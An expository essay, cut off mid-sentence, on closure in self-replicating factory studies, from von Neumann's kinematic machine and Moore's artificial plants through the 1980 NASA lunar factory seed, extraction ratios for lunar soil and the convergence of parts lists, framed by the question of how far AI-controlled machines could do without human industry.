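# Closure in self-replicating factory studies and what it implies for AI independence from human industry

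## The idea of closure, from von Neumann's machine to the 1980 lunar factory

Closure is the degree to which a system can itself supply everything needed to build and run a copy of itself. The term comes from the engineering study of self-replicating machines, especially factories. An ordinary car plant has little closure because it buys its steel, its electricity, its welding robots and the chips inside those robots from other firms. A fully closed factory would dig up its own raw material, refine it, shape it into every part of every machine on the site (including furnaces and lathes), generate its own power and direct its own work. Nobody has built one, and the idea exists mostly in paper designs. The best known is a lunar factory that a small team designed for NASA in the summer of 1980.

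The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. AI systems depend on chips, power stations and data centres that people build and repair. How much of that industry could machines under AI control take over, and what would they still need from people? The answer depends on what closure means and on how much the older studies established. Those studies go back to a thought experiment from 1948.

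### Von Neumann's kinematic machine

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and one of the founders of computer design, wanted to know whether a machine could make another machine as complicated as itself. Living things reproduce without getting simpler, and over long stretches of evolution they have become more complex. But in a 1948 lecture, published in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann laid out a decent argument that a machine could not do the same. If machine A can build machine B, then A must contain a complete description of B, plus the equipment to read the description and carry it out. So A ought to be more complicated than B, and each generation simpler than the one before.

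To resolve the conflict, von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir of spare parts. He thought that about a dozen kinds of part would be enough, with large numbers of each. The logician Arthur Burks, who edited and completed von Neumann's unfinished work on the subject, describes the design in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (1969). The parts include switches and delays for building a computer, rigid girders, a muscle-like part that moves things, a sensing part that recognises the other kinds, and two parts that weld pieces together and cut them apart. People call the design the kinematic machine because it models motion and contact but leaves out force and energy.

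The machine's instructions are on a tape made of the same parts as everything else. The tape is a zigzag chain of girders in which each joint stores one binary digit, a one if a girder sticks out from it and a zero if not.

To build a copy of itself, the machine reads from the tape which part it needs next, then takes hold of whatever part drifts into reach and tests it. A girder, for example, will not carry a signal, while a muscle contracts when it receives one, as Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a long survey of the field. The machine throws back wrong parts until it finds the right one, then finds the next part in the same way and joins the two. Eventually a second machine is floating beside the first, complete except for its instructions. The parent then goes through its tape again, this time copying it joint by joint instead of following the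 instructions. It attaches the copy to the new machine and switches the new machine on.

Self-reproduction depends on using the same tape twice, first to build from and then to copy. In von Neumann's notation, A is a device that builds whatever an instruction I describes, and B is a device that copies any instruction it receives. C is a controller that runs A, then B, then inserts the copied instruction into the newly built object and releases the object. Together they form D = A + B + C. The instruction that describes D is I(D), and inserting it into D gives the self-reproducing machine, D + I(D). When this machine runs, A builds a new D from I(D), B copies I(D), and C inserts the copy into the new D, producing another D + I(D).

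The instruction describes only D, not D + I(D). This avoids the old objection that a machine with a full description of itself would also need a description of that description, and so on for ever. The tape does not have to contain its own description because a copying device can duplicate it without interpreting it. Living cells similarly use DNA both to make proteins and as the pattern for more DNA, though biologists worked out that mechanism only after the lecture.

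If we make a small change to the scheme, replacing I(D) with an instruction that describes both D and some other object F, the machine will produce an F as well as a copy of itself. This is the basic idea behind the self-replicating factory, which multiplies and also produces goods. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, calls this type a "maker-replicator" and traces the concept to von Neumann.

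The argument proves that self-reproduction involves no contradiction, although the kinematic version is strictly a sketch of a proof. Von Neumann never designed the machine in full. To make the reasoning rigorous, he turned to a more abstract model, a grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states. In that model he showed how to design a universal constructor, a pattern that can build any passive pattern in the grid from a description, including a copy of itself, which settles the logical question. Burks noted that the parts of the kinematic machine are far larger than atoms and molecules, so the system can model only the organisation and control of reproduction, not its physics or chemistry.

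Von Neumann's machine draws working parts, such as switches and muscles, ready-made from a reservoir, so the model doesn't cover how raw matter becomes parts. The machine also has no power supply. Von Neumann left the fuel problem for later, perhaps to be solved by adding batteries to the reservoir. *From Idea to Reality* adds that the design has no means of looking after itself, so damage from outside could easily stop it.

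Von Neumann warned in 1949 that if the parts are chosen to be too large and capable, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". The NASA team later gave an extreme example, which appears in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the published proceedings of the 1980 study. It describes a row of industrial robots that are complete, except that every robot but the first lacks a fuse. The first robot picks a fuse off a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which then starts to work. In a sense the first robot has reproduced, as would a machine that could assemble itself out of a hot gas of mixed atoms, but the two feats have almost nothing else in common. The team concluded that replication lies on a continuum, and that a machine's place on it depends on how much order the surroundings already contain.

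They also estimated that a program for von Neumann's grid machine might take about a million bits, while one for a factory that had to start from lunar soil might take up to a trillion.

### Moore's artificial living plants

The mathematician Edward F. Moore was the first to propose a practical self-reproducing machine that would find its own materials, in his article "Artificial Living Plants" (*Scientific American*, October 1956). Moore doubted that anyone would build von Neumann's machine, since it would be useful only as a demonstration. His own machine would copy itself "not from artificial parts in a stock room but from materials in nature". Freitas and Merkle reprint the passage at length.

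Moore proposed putting the first self-replicating plant on a beach. The air would supply nitrogen, oxygen and argon, the sea would supply magnesium, sodium, chlorine and several other elements, and the sand would supply silicon "and possibly aluminum and iron". A solar battery or a steam engine would power the plant with sunlight. The plant would use these elements to make wires, gears, relays, pipes and tanks, then assemble them into another plant. The owner would harvest the plants for their materials, as a farmer harvests cotton. Moore saw that their growth might make them worthwhile. An ordinary factory makes goods at a constant rate, while a population that started with one plant and doubled every year would reach about 1.07 billion after thirty years.

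Moore also saw that the engineers' work would lie in choosing a list of materials and designing an automatic process for making each one. He wanted that list "as short as possible", because each material can require others. If the design calls for copper wire, the plant needs a way to find copper, a smelter and a machine for drawing wire, all made from materials on the same list. If the smelter's lining needs a mineral that is not yet on the list, the list grows again. Moore's "possibly" therefore matters, because an ordinary relay has an iron core. Freitas and Merkle credit him with nearly anticipating the later engineering of closure, which seems fair because he recognized the difficulty, although he did not have the word for it.

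### NASA's question

NASA's interest in self-replicating machinery came from a cost problem. In June 1979, a working group at a NASA workshop in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. It estimated that 100 tons of ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years, while machinery that first multiplied itself would take less than 20. Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, described the idea in a public speech that September.

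The following summer the agency brought 65 scientists and engineers to the University of Santa Clara in California for a ten-week study of automation in space. The study's leaders had quietly decided to avoid full self-replication, which was controversial, but Frosch visited in the third week and insisted that somebody take it on. Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen then split off to form their own team. The four had less than eight weeks, which explains the state of the design. This account comes from a book by Freitas and Merkle, and it is an insider's account, since Freitas was on the team and edited its report.

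The 1980 lunar factory study started from a problem von Neumann had left out. The machine in his kinematic model operates in a universe that provides exactly the parts it needs. For a system without such a supply, the study's general question is whether its function equals or exceeds its structure. Function here means what the factory can put out, and structure means what it consists of and consumes. If the output falls short, the factory cannot fully replicate on its own. Otherwise, replication may be possible, but a factory that can make each thing it needs could still fail because it cannot make enough or make it in time.

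The simplest case is parts closure, the ability to make every component of every machine in the system, including the machines that make components. The team's test is to imagine taking the whole factory apart and ask whether the original factory could have made each piece. If it could not have made even one of them, it lacks parts closure.

Besides this test, the team named three requirements. Matter closure is the ability to handle matter in all the ways that complete self-construction requires. It includes parts closure and materials closure, the ability to obtain enough of every needed chemical element and material from local raw matter. Energy closure is the ability to generate enough usable power with equipment the system can build itself. A lunar factory powered by a nuclear reactor from Earth would not meet this requirement, because any factory it built would have no power unless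 another reactor arrived. Information closure is the ability to direct all production and repair without outside instruction.

A factory could build material copies of itself while people supplied the information. The team considered a lunar factory whose on-site computer merely passed along commands from workers on Earth. They even allowed for people living inside the factory and helping it reproduce.

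A plan for laboratory demonstrations shows how parts closure and materials closure differ in practice. Phase A would be a laboratory version of von Neumann's machine. A robot arm would assemble a duplicate of itself from ready-made parts and load its own program into the duplicate, which would then have to build a third arm to show that it could replicate too. Phase B would add parts for other products. In Phase C the robot would get only metal bars, ingots and sheets instead of ready-made parts. It would have to make its own parts, the machines that make them, and the parts of those machines, which is parts closure. Phase D would supply only ore and soil, which brings in materials closure. The team expected C to be much harder than A or B, and D to be the hardest.

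Each kind of closure also comes in degrees of strictness. Qualitative closure means that the factory can make all the parts it needs, quantitative closure that it can make enough of them, and throughput closure that it can make them fast enough. A workshop that can make a ball bearing passes the first test. It fails the second if a copy of the factory needs ten thousand bearings and the steel runs out after one thousand. It fails the third if there is enough steel but the bearings would take forty years to make and the design allows one year.

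A factory that can meet only some of its own needs has partial closure, so it can replicate only while someone outside supplies the rest. Parts and materials that it must import because it cannot make them, or cannot make them economically, are nicknamed "vitamins", after the nutrients that animals must get from food. Freitas and Merkle give the example of vitamin C, which humans must eat but most other vertebrates can make. Microelectronics and precision parts are the usual candidates, and the space-manufacturing studies that the NASA team consulted put the imported share at 4 to 10 percent.

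The team adopted the Tukey ratio to measure that share. It is the mass supplied from outside divided by the mass of all inputs needed to replicate, so zero means full closure. If a copy of a factory weighs 100 tons and 4 tons of it come from Earth, the ratio is 0.04. The ratio was originally defined as the inverse, and older papers may use it that way.

The ratio has two weaknesses. First, its definition does not state whether "all inputs" means only finished material or everything that goes into the hoppers. The lunar factory would have to dig several thousand tons of soil to make 100 tons of machinery, and if that soil counts as an input, the 4 tons from Earth are only around a tenth of one percent of the total. The figure of 4 to 10 percent for vitamins makes sense only if inputs are finished material. Second, under any definition, the ratio measures inputs by weight, which does not show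 how much the factory needs them. A factory that has to import only a few grams of control chips has a ratio close to zero, but it cannot make a working copy without them.

The word "closure" also invites confusion with physics, where a closed or isolated system exchanges nothing with its surroundings. One source that the NASA team quotes correctly pointed out that a truly isolated system could not replicate without breaking the laws of thermodynamics. A factory that turns loose soil into ordered machinery reduces disorder in one place, which it can do only by taking in concentrated energy and getting rid of waste heat. A closed factory is not isolated, because it still takes in sunlight and soil and gives off heat. Closure requires that these flows be local in origin and that the factory manage them itself, so the solar cells must be part of the system, although the sun need not be.

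### The 100-ton seed

The team produced two designs. In one, which drew on von Tiesenhausen's work, a complete factory builds separate complete factories. The other, which drew on Freitas's, is the one people usually mean by "the NASA lunar factory". It begins as a seed, the initial set of machines from which the factory grows. The 100-ton seed lands on the Moon and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. The factory then expands outward, and it can also build seeds for other sites when required.

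After the landing, mobile robots put up a small temporary solar array and the first three radio stations of a grid that the machines use to find their positions. Mining robots, which resemble front loaders, level the site. Five paving robots then melt the lunar soil in place with focused sunlight, forming a floor of flat basalt slabs. To supply the factory, the mining robots strip-mine a ring-shaped pit around it, carry the soil in and dump the slag back along the pit's inner edge so that the floor can later expand over it.

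The factory floor consists of two identical halves, each with its own chain of production. In the chemical processing sector, electric fields separate the soil into minerals, and hydrofluoric acid helps break these down into elements and industrial chemicals. The fabrication sector casts parts in aluminium, magnesium, iron, steel and basalt, and finishes the difficult ones with lasers. It is also supposed to make electronic components. The parts go to an automatic warehouse, and assembly robots take them from there to build and inspect subassemblies. Mobile robots then use the subassemblies for repairs or carry them to the edge of the disc, where they become new machinery. A central computer, partly underground for protection against radiation, runs the factory. A canopy of solar cells covers the factory on a light frame three or four metres up, and grows with the floor.

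Freitas and Gilbreath give a mass for each subsystem, assuming that the seed makes 100 tons of its own components in a working year. The assembly figure below is the sum of their entries for assembly robots, warehouse, transport vehicles and repair robots.

| Subsystem | Estimated mass (kg) |
|---|---|
| Transponder network (radio stations) | 1,000 |
| Paving robots | 12,000 |
| Mining robots | 4,400 |
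| Chemical processing | 15,300–76,400 |
| Fabrication | 137–20,400 |
| Assembly | 6,083–7,150 |
| Central computer | 2,200 |
| Solar canopy | 22,000 |
| Total | 63,100–145,600 |

The column adds up, apart from rounding. Nearly all of the spread between the low and high totals comes from chemical processing, where the high estimate is five times the low one, and fabrication, where it is about 150 times the low one. Closure depends chiefly on these two sectors because they turn soil into parts. In the fabrication line, the original table also lists 3,000 kilograms, in brackets, for making electronics, which cannot fit within the sector's low estimate of 137 kilograms. The lightest version of the seed therefore leaves out the equipment for making its own chips.

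The team gave several reasons for choosing 100 tons. NASA could plausibly deliver that mass, which is very roughly the lunar payload of four Apollo missions. Some equipment could not be made much smaller. The smallest workable acid-leaching plant weighs about 1,000 kilograms, and the design already calls for two of 1,250 kilograms each. Freitas had earlier argued for a 433-ton seed in a study of a self-reproducing interstellar probe, while other researchers had estimated 15 to 107 tons for lunar factories that replicate only in part. The team describes 100 tons as an "intermediate trial value". Frosch and others had already used the number in public, and the team thought a definite mass would help people get a feel for an unfamiliar idea.

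These are sensible reasons for choosing 100 tons as a working number, but nobody derived it by listing every part of a closed factory and adding the machines needed to make those parts. The trial value even falls inside the range for factories that were only partly self-replicating. In their discussion of closure, the team wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" remained unknown, so 100 tons should not be read as an estimate of it.

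The replication time is the time a system takes to produce its own mass in working copies of its own machinery. The team took one year as a trial figure, for reasons it described as similar to those behind the seed mass. The subsystem estimates partly check this figure. If the machinery for an output of 100 tons a year weighs between 63 and 146 tons, it needs between 0.63 and 1.46 years to produce its own mass, a range that includes one year. This gives the figure some support, since the estimates could have put the machinery at a thousand tons and the time at ten years. But the check assumes that the output includes every kind of part the seed contains, and whether it does is the question of closure.

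The year is also a working year, which takes up two calendar years in the report's growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon is in the dark half the time. The robots spend another working year at the start laying the floor and unpacking the seed.

The team described its mass and power figures as "only crude estimates" of what would have to become a very complex and exacting design. They meant the seed primarily as a "proof of principle" and considered its feasibility "at least tentatively demonstrated". They concluded that complete closure was achievable in principle, but that partial closure might make more sense in the near term for economic and practical reasons. Freitas and Zachary (1981) presented the same 100-ton design at a conference on space manufacturing the following May, with an analysis of how much raw soil it would have to process.

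A more exacting design never followed. The NASA leaders who came in with the new administration in 1981 chose not to fund the work, and von Tiesenhausen's proposal for a further study of how to achieve closure apparently was never pursued. In June 1983 Frosch, who had left the agency by then, wrote to Freitas that he knew of no one working seriously on self-replicating systems.

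## Materials closure and the cost of the last few percent

The 1980 team never drew up a full parts list for its factory, but it used laboratory analyses of Apollo soil samples to calculate how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get the chemical elements it needs. This calculation tests quantitative materials closure. Its main finding is that reaching 90 percent closure takes little soil, but the last few percent can take an enormous amount.

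### The extraction ratio

The extraction ratio is the number of kilograms of raw material that a factory must process for each kilogram of finished product. Freitas and Gilbreath define it first for a single element. Let Iₙ be the share of element n in the soil, Eₙ the fraction of it that the chemical plant manages to recover, and Oₙ its share of the finished product, all by mass. A kilogram of soil then yields Eₙ × Iₙ kilograms of the element, and a kilogram of product needs Oₙ kilograms of it. Dividing the need by the yield gives the ratio for that element:

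Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

A high ratio can mean that the soil contains little of the element or that the product uses a lot of it. Iron is plentiful on the Moon, but a factory built mostly of steel still has to process several kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery to get enough.

The ratio for the whole product, R, depends on how the chemical plant extracts elements from the soil. If the plant takes only one element from each batch before dumping the rest, every element needs its own batch and R is the sum of the separate ratios. If the plant takes the elements out of the same batch one after another, the factory needs only enough soil for the element with the highest ratio, because that soil also contains enough of the others. Freitas and Gilbreath assume this sequential method, which is the more favourable of the two.

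Suppose the factory processes soil at a ratio R that is lower than the highest Rₙ. It still gets all it needs of each element whose Rₙ is no greater than R, but only the fraction R/Rₙ of what it needs of any other element. The closure for an element, Cₙ, is therefore Oₙ in the first case and Oₙ × (R/Rₙ) in the second. The total closure is the sum of Cₙ over all the elements, which is the share of the product's mass that the soil can supply.

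### A product with a little copper in it

Consider a product that is 50 percent iron, 30 percent aluminium, 19.9 percent silicon and 0.1 percent copper. The soil figures below are Freitas and Gilbreath's averages for the lunar maria, the Moon's dark basalt plains. The recovery efficiency is 0.93, their assumption for every element.

| Element | Share of product | Share of soil | Soil needed (kg per kg of product) |
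|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 50% | 13.2% | 4.1 |
| Aluminium | 30% | 6.8% | 4.7 |
| Silicon | 19.9% | 20.4% | 1.0 |
| Copper | 0.1% | 0.00144% | 74.7 |

The iron figure, for example, is 0.50 / (0.93 × 0.132). If the factory processes 4.74 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, it gets just enough aluminium and more than enough iron and silicon. Those three make up 99.9 percent of the product. The same soil also provides about 6 percent of the copper, so total closure is slightly above 99.9 percent. To get the rest of the copper, the factory has to process almost 75 kilograms of soil, nearly 16 times as much, for less than a thousandth of the product's mass. (If the plant took only one element from each batch, the total would be about 85 kilograms, so the assumption of sequential extraction matters little when one element dominates.)

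A 100-ton factory with this composition would need 474 tons of soil to supply everything except copper. It would still be short 94 kilograms of copper, which it could import or extract from another 7,000 tons of soil.

At first, each kilogram of soil supplies useful amounts of iron, aluminium and silicon, so the factory reaches 90 percent closure at a ratio of only 3.8. Once it has enough of those three, each extra kilogram adds only about 13 milligrams of copper and the rest is slag, so the ratio rises sharply.

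### Three guesses at what a factory consists of

To apply this method to a real factory, the team needed to know what the factory was made of. It had no parts list, so it tried three substitutes, hoping they would converge on a useful estimate. The first, which Freitas had already used in his interstellar probe study, was a mix of 84 elements based on US consumption from 1972 to 1976. The second was "demandite", an imaginary substance with the average composition of the non-renewable materials people use, excluding fuels. It contained 28 elements and was based on American figures for 1968. The third was a direct estimate of the composition of the team's own lunar factory, which included 18 elements.

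| Product mix | Number of elements | Ratio for full closure | Soil for a 100-ton factory (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry | 84 | 2,984 | 298,400 |
| Demandite | 28 | 1,631 | 163,100 |
| Lunar factory | 18 | 45 | 4,500 |

The highest of the three estimates is 66 times the lowest. They are closer on the earlier part of the curve, where all three mixes pass 90 percent closure at a ratio between 2 and 14.

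Freitas and Gilbreath write that the last part of materials closure requires one to three orders of magnitude more raw material (10 to 1,000 times as much). Freitas and Zachary give the same three results but a range of one to four orders of magnitude. The smaller range fits the numbers better, since even an increase in the ratio from 2 to 2,984 is about 1,500-fold, only slightly more than three orders. The larger range may include the human body, which the team plotted for comparison and which would reach full closure only at a ratio of 107,527.

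The team's own design needs much less soil than these ranges suggest. Its ratio rises from at least 2 to 45, so the last tenth of closure multiplies the soil needed by at most 23. Processing 4,500 tons in a year would take a modest mining operation, handling about 12 tons a day. The extreme ratios come from the two mixes modeled on a whole country's consumption, including its farms and households.

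Freitas and Gilbreath suggest that a factory needs less raw material if it uses fewer elements and those elements are common and easy to extract. Their numbers mainly support the importance of using common, easily extracted elements. Going from 84 elements to 28 reduces the ratio by less than half, while going from 28 to 18 divides it by 36. When elements are extracted sequentially, a single rare or hard-to-extract element sets the total amount of raw material needed, so removing fifty others makes no difference if that one stays.

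A ratio of 45 also puts tight limits on the design. From 4,500 tons of average maria soil, a factory could recover about 60 kilograms of copper and 11 grams of gold, which would have to be enough for all the motors, cables and electrical contacts in 100 tons of robots and furnaces. The calculation assumes that engineers could build the factory within these limits. Full closure here means only that the soil can supply the 18 elements on the list, not that those elements are enough. If the designers left out an element that the machines need, the true ratio could be far higher.

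The efficiency of 0.93 is another weak assumption. Freitas and Gilbreath use it for every element "for simplicity". It is plausible for iron, which makes up an eighth of the soil, but much less so for elements present at a few parts per million or less, and these tend to determine the ratio of soil to product. If the plant in the copper example recovered only 10 percent of the copper, it would need nearly 700 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product instead of 75.

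The method also counts elements, not finished materials. Lunar soil is one-fifth silicon, so silicon hardly affects the ratio, but a solar cell needs silicon of very high purity and the formula treats all silicon alike. The ratio also leaves out the extra diggers and chemical equipment needed to process more soil, which the factory must copy too. The chemical processing sector of the 100-ton seed weighs at least 15 tons. If it had to handle 66 times as much soil as the 18-element design requires, and grew in proportion, it would weigh about 1,000 tons. At an output of 100 tons a year, the factory would then take more than ten years to reproduce, so it would fail on throughput even though it could in principle get enough of every element.

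### Importing the remainder or designing it out

Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that it may be cheaper to stop at 90 or 95 percent closure and import the other 5 to 10 percent from Earth as vitamins. If a factory must have full closure, they advise engineers to match the design to the local soil as closely as possible, using elements that are abundant and easy to extract.

A single factory is better off importing 94 kilograms of copper than digging 7,000 tons of soil to extract it, but each new factory needs its own shipment. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) says that nearly full closure is "vastly easier" than full closure, but that the gap leads to very high launch masses once the industry grows exponentially. It proposes starting with a simple system that cannot replicate itself and letting it develop towards closure. The first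 machines would use poor materials to build a cruder, less efficient second generation, and later generations would improve on it. Even after reaching full closure, the industry might never strictly replicate, because each generation could keep building something more advanced than itself.

Redesign can work very well when the scarce element has a common substitute. The copper in the example might be for wiring, and aluminium also conducts electricity, although the wire has to be thicker to carry the same current. If aluminium replaces all the copper, the product needs 4.8 kilograms of soil per kilogram instead of 75, and closure is complete.

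*How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery 2020) applies this approach to an entire lunar factory. Alex Ellery is a space engineer at Carleton University whose proposed self-replicating machine would weigh about 10 tonnes, a tenth of the NASA seed. Ellery began with what a general-purpose space robot has to do, then worked out a short list of materials that could do all of it and that the Moon could provide. The paper calls this designer's list "demandite", borrowing a word for the materials a nation consumes. The list has to cover metals, ceramics, glasses, plastics and oils, as well as the chemicals for processing them.

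Most of the material in Ellery's design comes from a few minerals. Anorthite, a feldspar common in the lunar highlands, supplies aluminium, calcium and silicon, and ilmenite, an oxide of iron and titanium, yields iron when heated with hydrogen. For plastics, Ellery chooses silicones, which need less of the Moon's scarce carbon because their backbone is silicon and oxygen. Nickel, cobalt, tungsten and selenium would come from iron meteorites that have landed on the Moon. The design uses vacuum tubes instead of microchips. After acid treatment separates the mixed minerals, the plant reduces the oxides to metal mainly through a single electrochemical process that works on almost any oxide. Without that separation, it would produce what Ellery calls "mongrel alloys", most of them of little use except perhaps as structural material.

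The NASA team wanted fewer, more common elements because this reduces the amount of soil needed. Ellery, much like Moore, wants a short list because the factory must also build the machinery for each process, which makes closure "exponentially more difficult with every additional part or material". "Exponentially" may be too strong, but the added machinery does make closure harder, and the extraction ratio does not measure this. The formula treats two elements with the same ratio as equally easy, even if one needs a magnet and the other a five-stage acid plant.

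The design still imports one material from Earth, ordinary salt, which supplies sodium and chlorine for the chemical processes. Chlorine is the main difficulty because, by Freitas and Gilbreath's figures, maria soil contains about 0.3 percent sodium but only 26 parts per million of chlorine. A calculation based only on the finished machines would miss the salt, since the factory would recycle it rather than build it into the machinery. But each new factory would need a starting stock, and more salt to replace any lost in recycling. Ellery presents this dependence as a safety feature, because people could stop the machines from replicating by withholding salt.

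Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, returns to the materials list to ask what traces an alien self-replicating probe might have left behind. The paper assumes that the need for closure would have constrained the probe's builders as it would constrain human engineers, so they too would have favoured common rock-forming minerals and the simplest technology that worked. They would also have used each material for several purposes. Aluminium, for example, can serve for structure, wiring, mirrors and radiators. Ellery argues that lunar minerals meet most of the material needs and that adding material from asteroids makes full closure possible.

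The paper's most detailed case is a nuclear reactor built from lunar materials, which shows how a short materials list reduces performance. The model is Magnox, an early British design that runs on natural uranium. Its control rods use a stainless steel with 18 percent chromium, 10 percent nickel, and 2 percent each of molybdenum and manganese. Ellery would leave out the molybdenum and manganese, on the grounds that they are scarce and complicated to extract, and adjust the design to allow for a weaker and softer steel. By Freitas and Gilbreath's averages for maria soil, a kilogram of the steel would need about 12 kilograms of soil for its manganese, 73 for its chromium, 640 for its nickel and 41,000 for its molybdenum. Leaving out the molybdenum therefore achieves more than any improvement in mining could. Manganese needs far less soil, so the case for leaving it out has to rest on the extra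 process needed to extract it.

A Magnox reactor turns only 25 to 30 percent of its heat into electricity. More advanced gas-cooled designs reach 40 or even 50 percent, but they run hotter and need more exotic alloys, and one type also needs zirconium. Ellery concludes that the wider range of materials makes the more efficient reactors unattractive on the Moon. A self-replicating factory may have to use machines that are worse than the best available because it must be able to make them.

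The materials list is still a paper design. Many of its reactions, such as the carbonyl process for purifying nickel, are established industrial chemistry, but no one has shown that they can be combined as the design requires, with all of the processes running together on local minerals, nearly all the reagents recovered, and the equipment made from the same short list of materials.

### Average soil and concentrated ore

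All the ratios from the 1980 study assume that the factory uses average maria soil as its raw material, with each scarce element spread thinly and evenly. This is a reasonable starting point for the Moon, which, as Ellery notes, has no enriched ores like Earth's because it has lacked the flowing water that helped to form them. Earth's ores contain particular elements at many times their average concentration, so a factory on Earth would not have to extract copper from ordinary ground.

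The difference is large enough to overturn the result. Suppose the same product, with its 0.1 percent copper, is made on Earth from four separate sources: iron ore that is 60 percent iron, bauxite that is 25 percent aluminium, quartz sand that is 46 percent silicon, and copper ore that is 0.5 percent copper. These grades are only illustrative, but none is unusually rich. Each source now supplies only one element, so the four amounts have to be added together. At the same efficiency of 0.93, they are 0.9, 1.3, 0.5 and 0.2 kilograms, for a total of about 2.9 kilograms of ore per kilogram of product. The copper, which required 75 kilograms of lunar soil, now requires about 200 grams of ore, so the curve no longer rises steeply at the end.

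The real advantage is somewhat smaller because the calculation leaves out the waste rock that mines must remove to reach the ore. Earth's accessible high-grade ores are also gradually running out, as Freitas and Gilbreath observe at the start of their case for lunar industry. But a factory on Earth would have to work through a great deal of ore before average lunar soil became a fair comparison. The ratio of 2,984 therefore does not show how much rock a self-sufficient industry on Earth would have to dig, whether people or AI systems ran it.

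Even the Moon is less uniform than the calculation assumes. Ellery reports estimates that soil in permanently shaded polar craters is 5 to 6 percent water ice by weight, which would give it about a hundred times as much hydrogen as the average in the NASA table. Some regions on the near side are rich in potassium, rare earth elements and phosphorus (KREEP). Ellery puts neodymium in KREEP deposits at 180 parts per million, nearly five times the maria average, so a factory there would need about a fifth as much soil for it. Iron meteorites are in effect small deposits of nickel ore. A lunar factory could therefore lower its ratio by choosing its site well, although the hydrogen, neodymium and nickel might be in three different places.

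Rich deposits do not reduce the number of processes a factory needs. A factory that uses 84 elements must be able to find, mine, separate and refine each of them, whether it is on Earth or the Moon, and to build all the equipment for those steps. Using ores can even require more equipment, because the factory needs a separate mine for each ore and vehicles to bring the ore back, whereas it could dig ordinary soil right outside its walls.

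## Parts closure and the machines that make machines

A factory that has extracted all the iron and aluminium it needs still has to turn the metal into parts. Making parts takes machines, and those machines are made of parts that also take machines to make. The factory has parts closure only if every such chain leads back to machines it already has.

A lathe cannot make another lathe alone. A member of NASA's advisory council had thought it would be easy to program a computer-controlled lathe to reproduce itself, since "a lathe can produce a lathe". Bradley (1980), in *First Attempt To Define A Self-Replicating System*, looked into what else the lathe would need. A lathe spins the workpiece against a cutting tool, so it is good at making round parts such as shafts, and it can cut screw threads. It can drill a hole along the centre of a round piece, but holes anywhere else need a drill press,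 and flat surfaces need a milling machine. A lathe has many flat surfaces and off-centre holes. The other two machines can make much of what the lathe cannot, and the lathe can make many of the shafts and screws that they need.

Bradley had visited a company in Muncy, Pennsylvania, that built farm and paper-mill machinery and repaired its own lathes, milling machines and presses. He thought the whole complex, with the possible exception of its foundry, could duplicate itself with human help.

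Bradley's criterion was in effect parts closure, which assumes that people supply the raw materials and energy and do all the handling. Bradley lists other things the shop would still need from outside, including motors or belts to drive the machines, abrasives, a way to heat tools to harden them, steel rods and plates, and computer chips for the robots that would replace the machinists. Making any of these in the factory would require a new production chain, as making copper wire would in Moore's artificial plant.

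Von Neumann's kinematic machine avoids the problem because its parts are supplied ready-made. *Parts closure in a kinematic self-replicating programmable constructor*, by Stevens, credits the NASA report with the first clear definition of parts closure. For machines of von Neumann's type, it redefines the term as the ability to recognise every kind of part they consist of. Stevens simulated a sorting device built from six kinds of part, all supplied ready-made.

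### How long the list gets

Freitas and Gilbreath give a simple condition for whether a factory can make all its own parts. If making each part on the factory's parts list requires, on average, r parts not yet on the list, then the list converges on a finite number when r is less than one. When r is one or more, the list never ends and closure is impossible. It makes most sense for r to count kinds of part, since a factory that can make one bolt can make another just like it.

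Take a design that starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and let r be 0.5. The machines that make the first 1,000 kinds add 500 new ones. The machines that make those 500 add 250, then 125, and so on. This is a geometric series, and if the list starts with N kinds of part its total is

N + Nr + Nr² + Nr³ + … = N / (1 − r)

With N at 1,000, the total depends heavily on r:

| New kinds needed per existing kind (r) | Final number of kinds | Rounds until a round adds fewer than one new kind |
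|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100,000 | 688 |
| 1 | no limit | never |

The first three designs can all close, but the one with r = 0.99 needs fifty times as many kinds of part as the one with r = 0.5. When r is near one, even a small error matters, since a true value of 0.98 instead of 0.99 would halve the number of kinds. An engineer would therefore have to know r very precisely to predict the size of a closed factory, and Freitas and Gilbreath don't estimate it.

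The ratio r is also unlikely to stay constant. Early on, almost every machine the engineer adds needs parts that are new to the design, so r could easily be above one. Later machines can reuse the same bolts, bearings and motors, which would lower r. Closure is still possible when r starts high, as long as it falls below one soon enough. For example, if r is 2 in the first round, 1 in the second and 0.5 from then on, a list of 1,000 kinds of part grows to 7,000 and then stops growing.

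In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), Ellery argues for a short list of parts and manufacturing processes as well as materials. The design relies heavily on the electric motor, because lathes, milling machines, drill presses, pumps, crushers and mining vehicles are all largely arrangements of motors. If they can all share one type of motor, its parts are added to the list only once, which is the practical case for standard parts. Bradley similarly proposed a universal machine that could turn, mill and drill, but this "one-machine shop" still needed a second, simpler machine to harden and sharpen its tools.

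Ellery again uses "exponentially" to describe the growth of the parts list, but for a given r the final list is proportional to the starting one. The total grows sharply as r approaches one. Standardisation helps because it shortens the starting list and makes each new machine less likely to add to it.

Looser tolerances also make parts closure easier. The NASA team advised designers to specify no finer finish or accuracy than a part needs. A bracket that works with an error of a tenth of a millimetre may be usable straight from the mould. If it has to be accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre, the factory may need a grinding machine, abrasives and a measuring instrument.

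### A finite set of machines

Two NASA researchers offered a general argument that the list must end. Georg von Tiesenhausen, who was on the 1980 team, and W. A. Darbro took up the problem of closure in a memorandum that July, *Self-replicating systems*. Their reasoning, as Freitas and Gilbreath report it, runs as follows:

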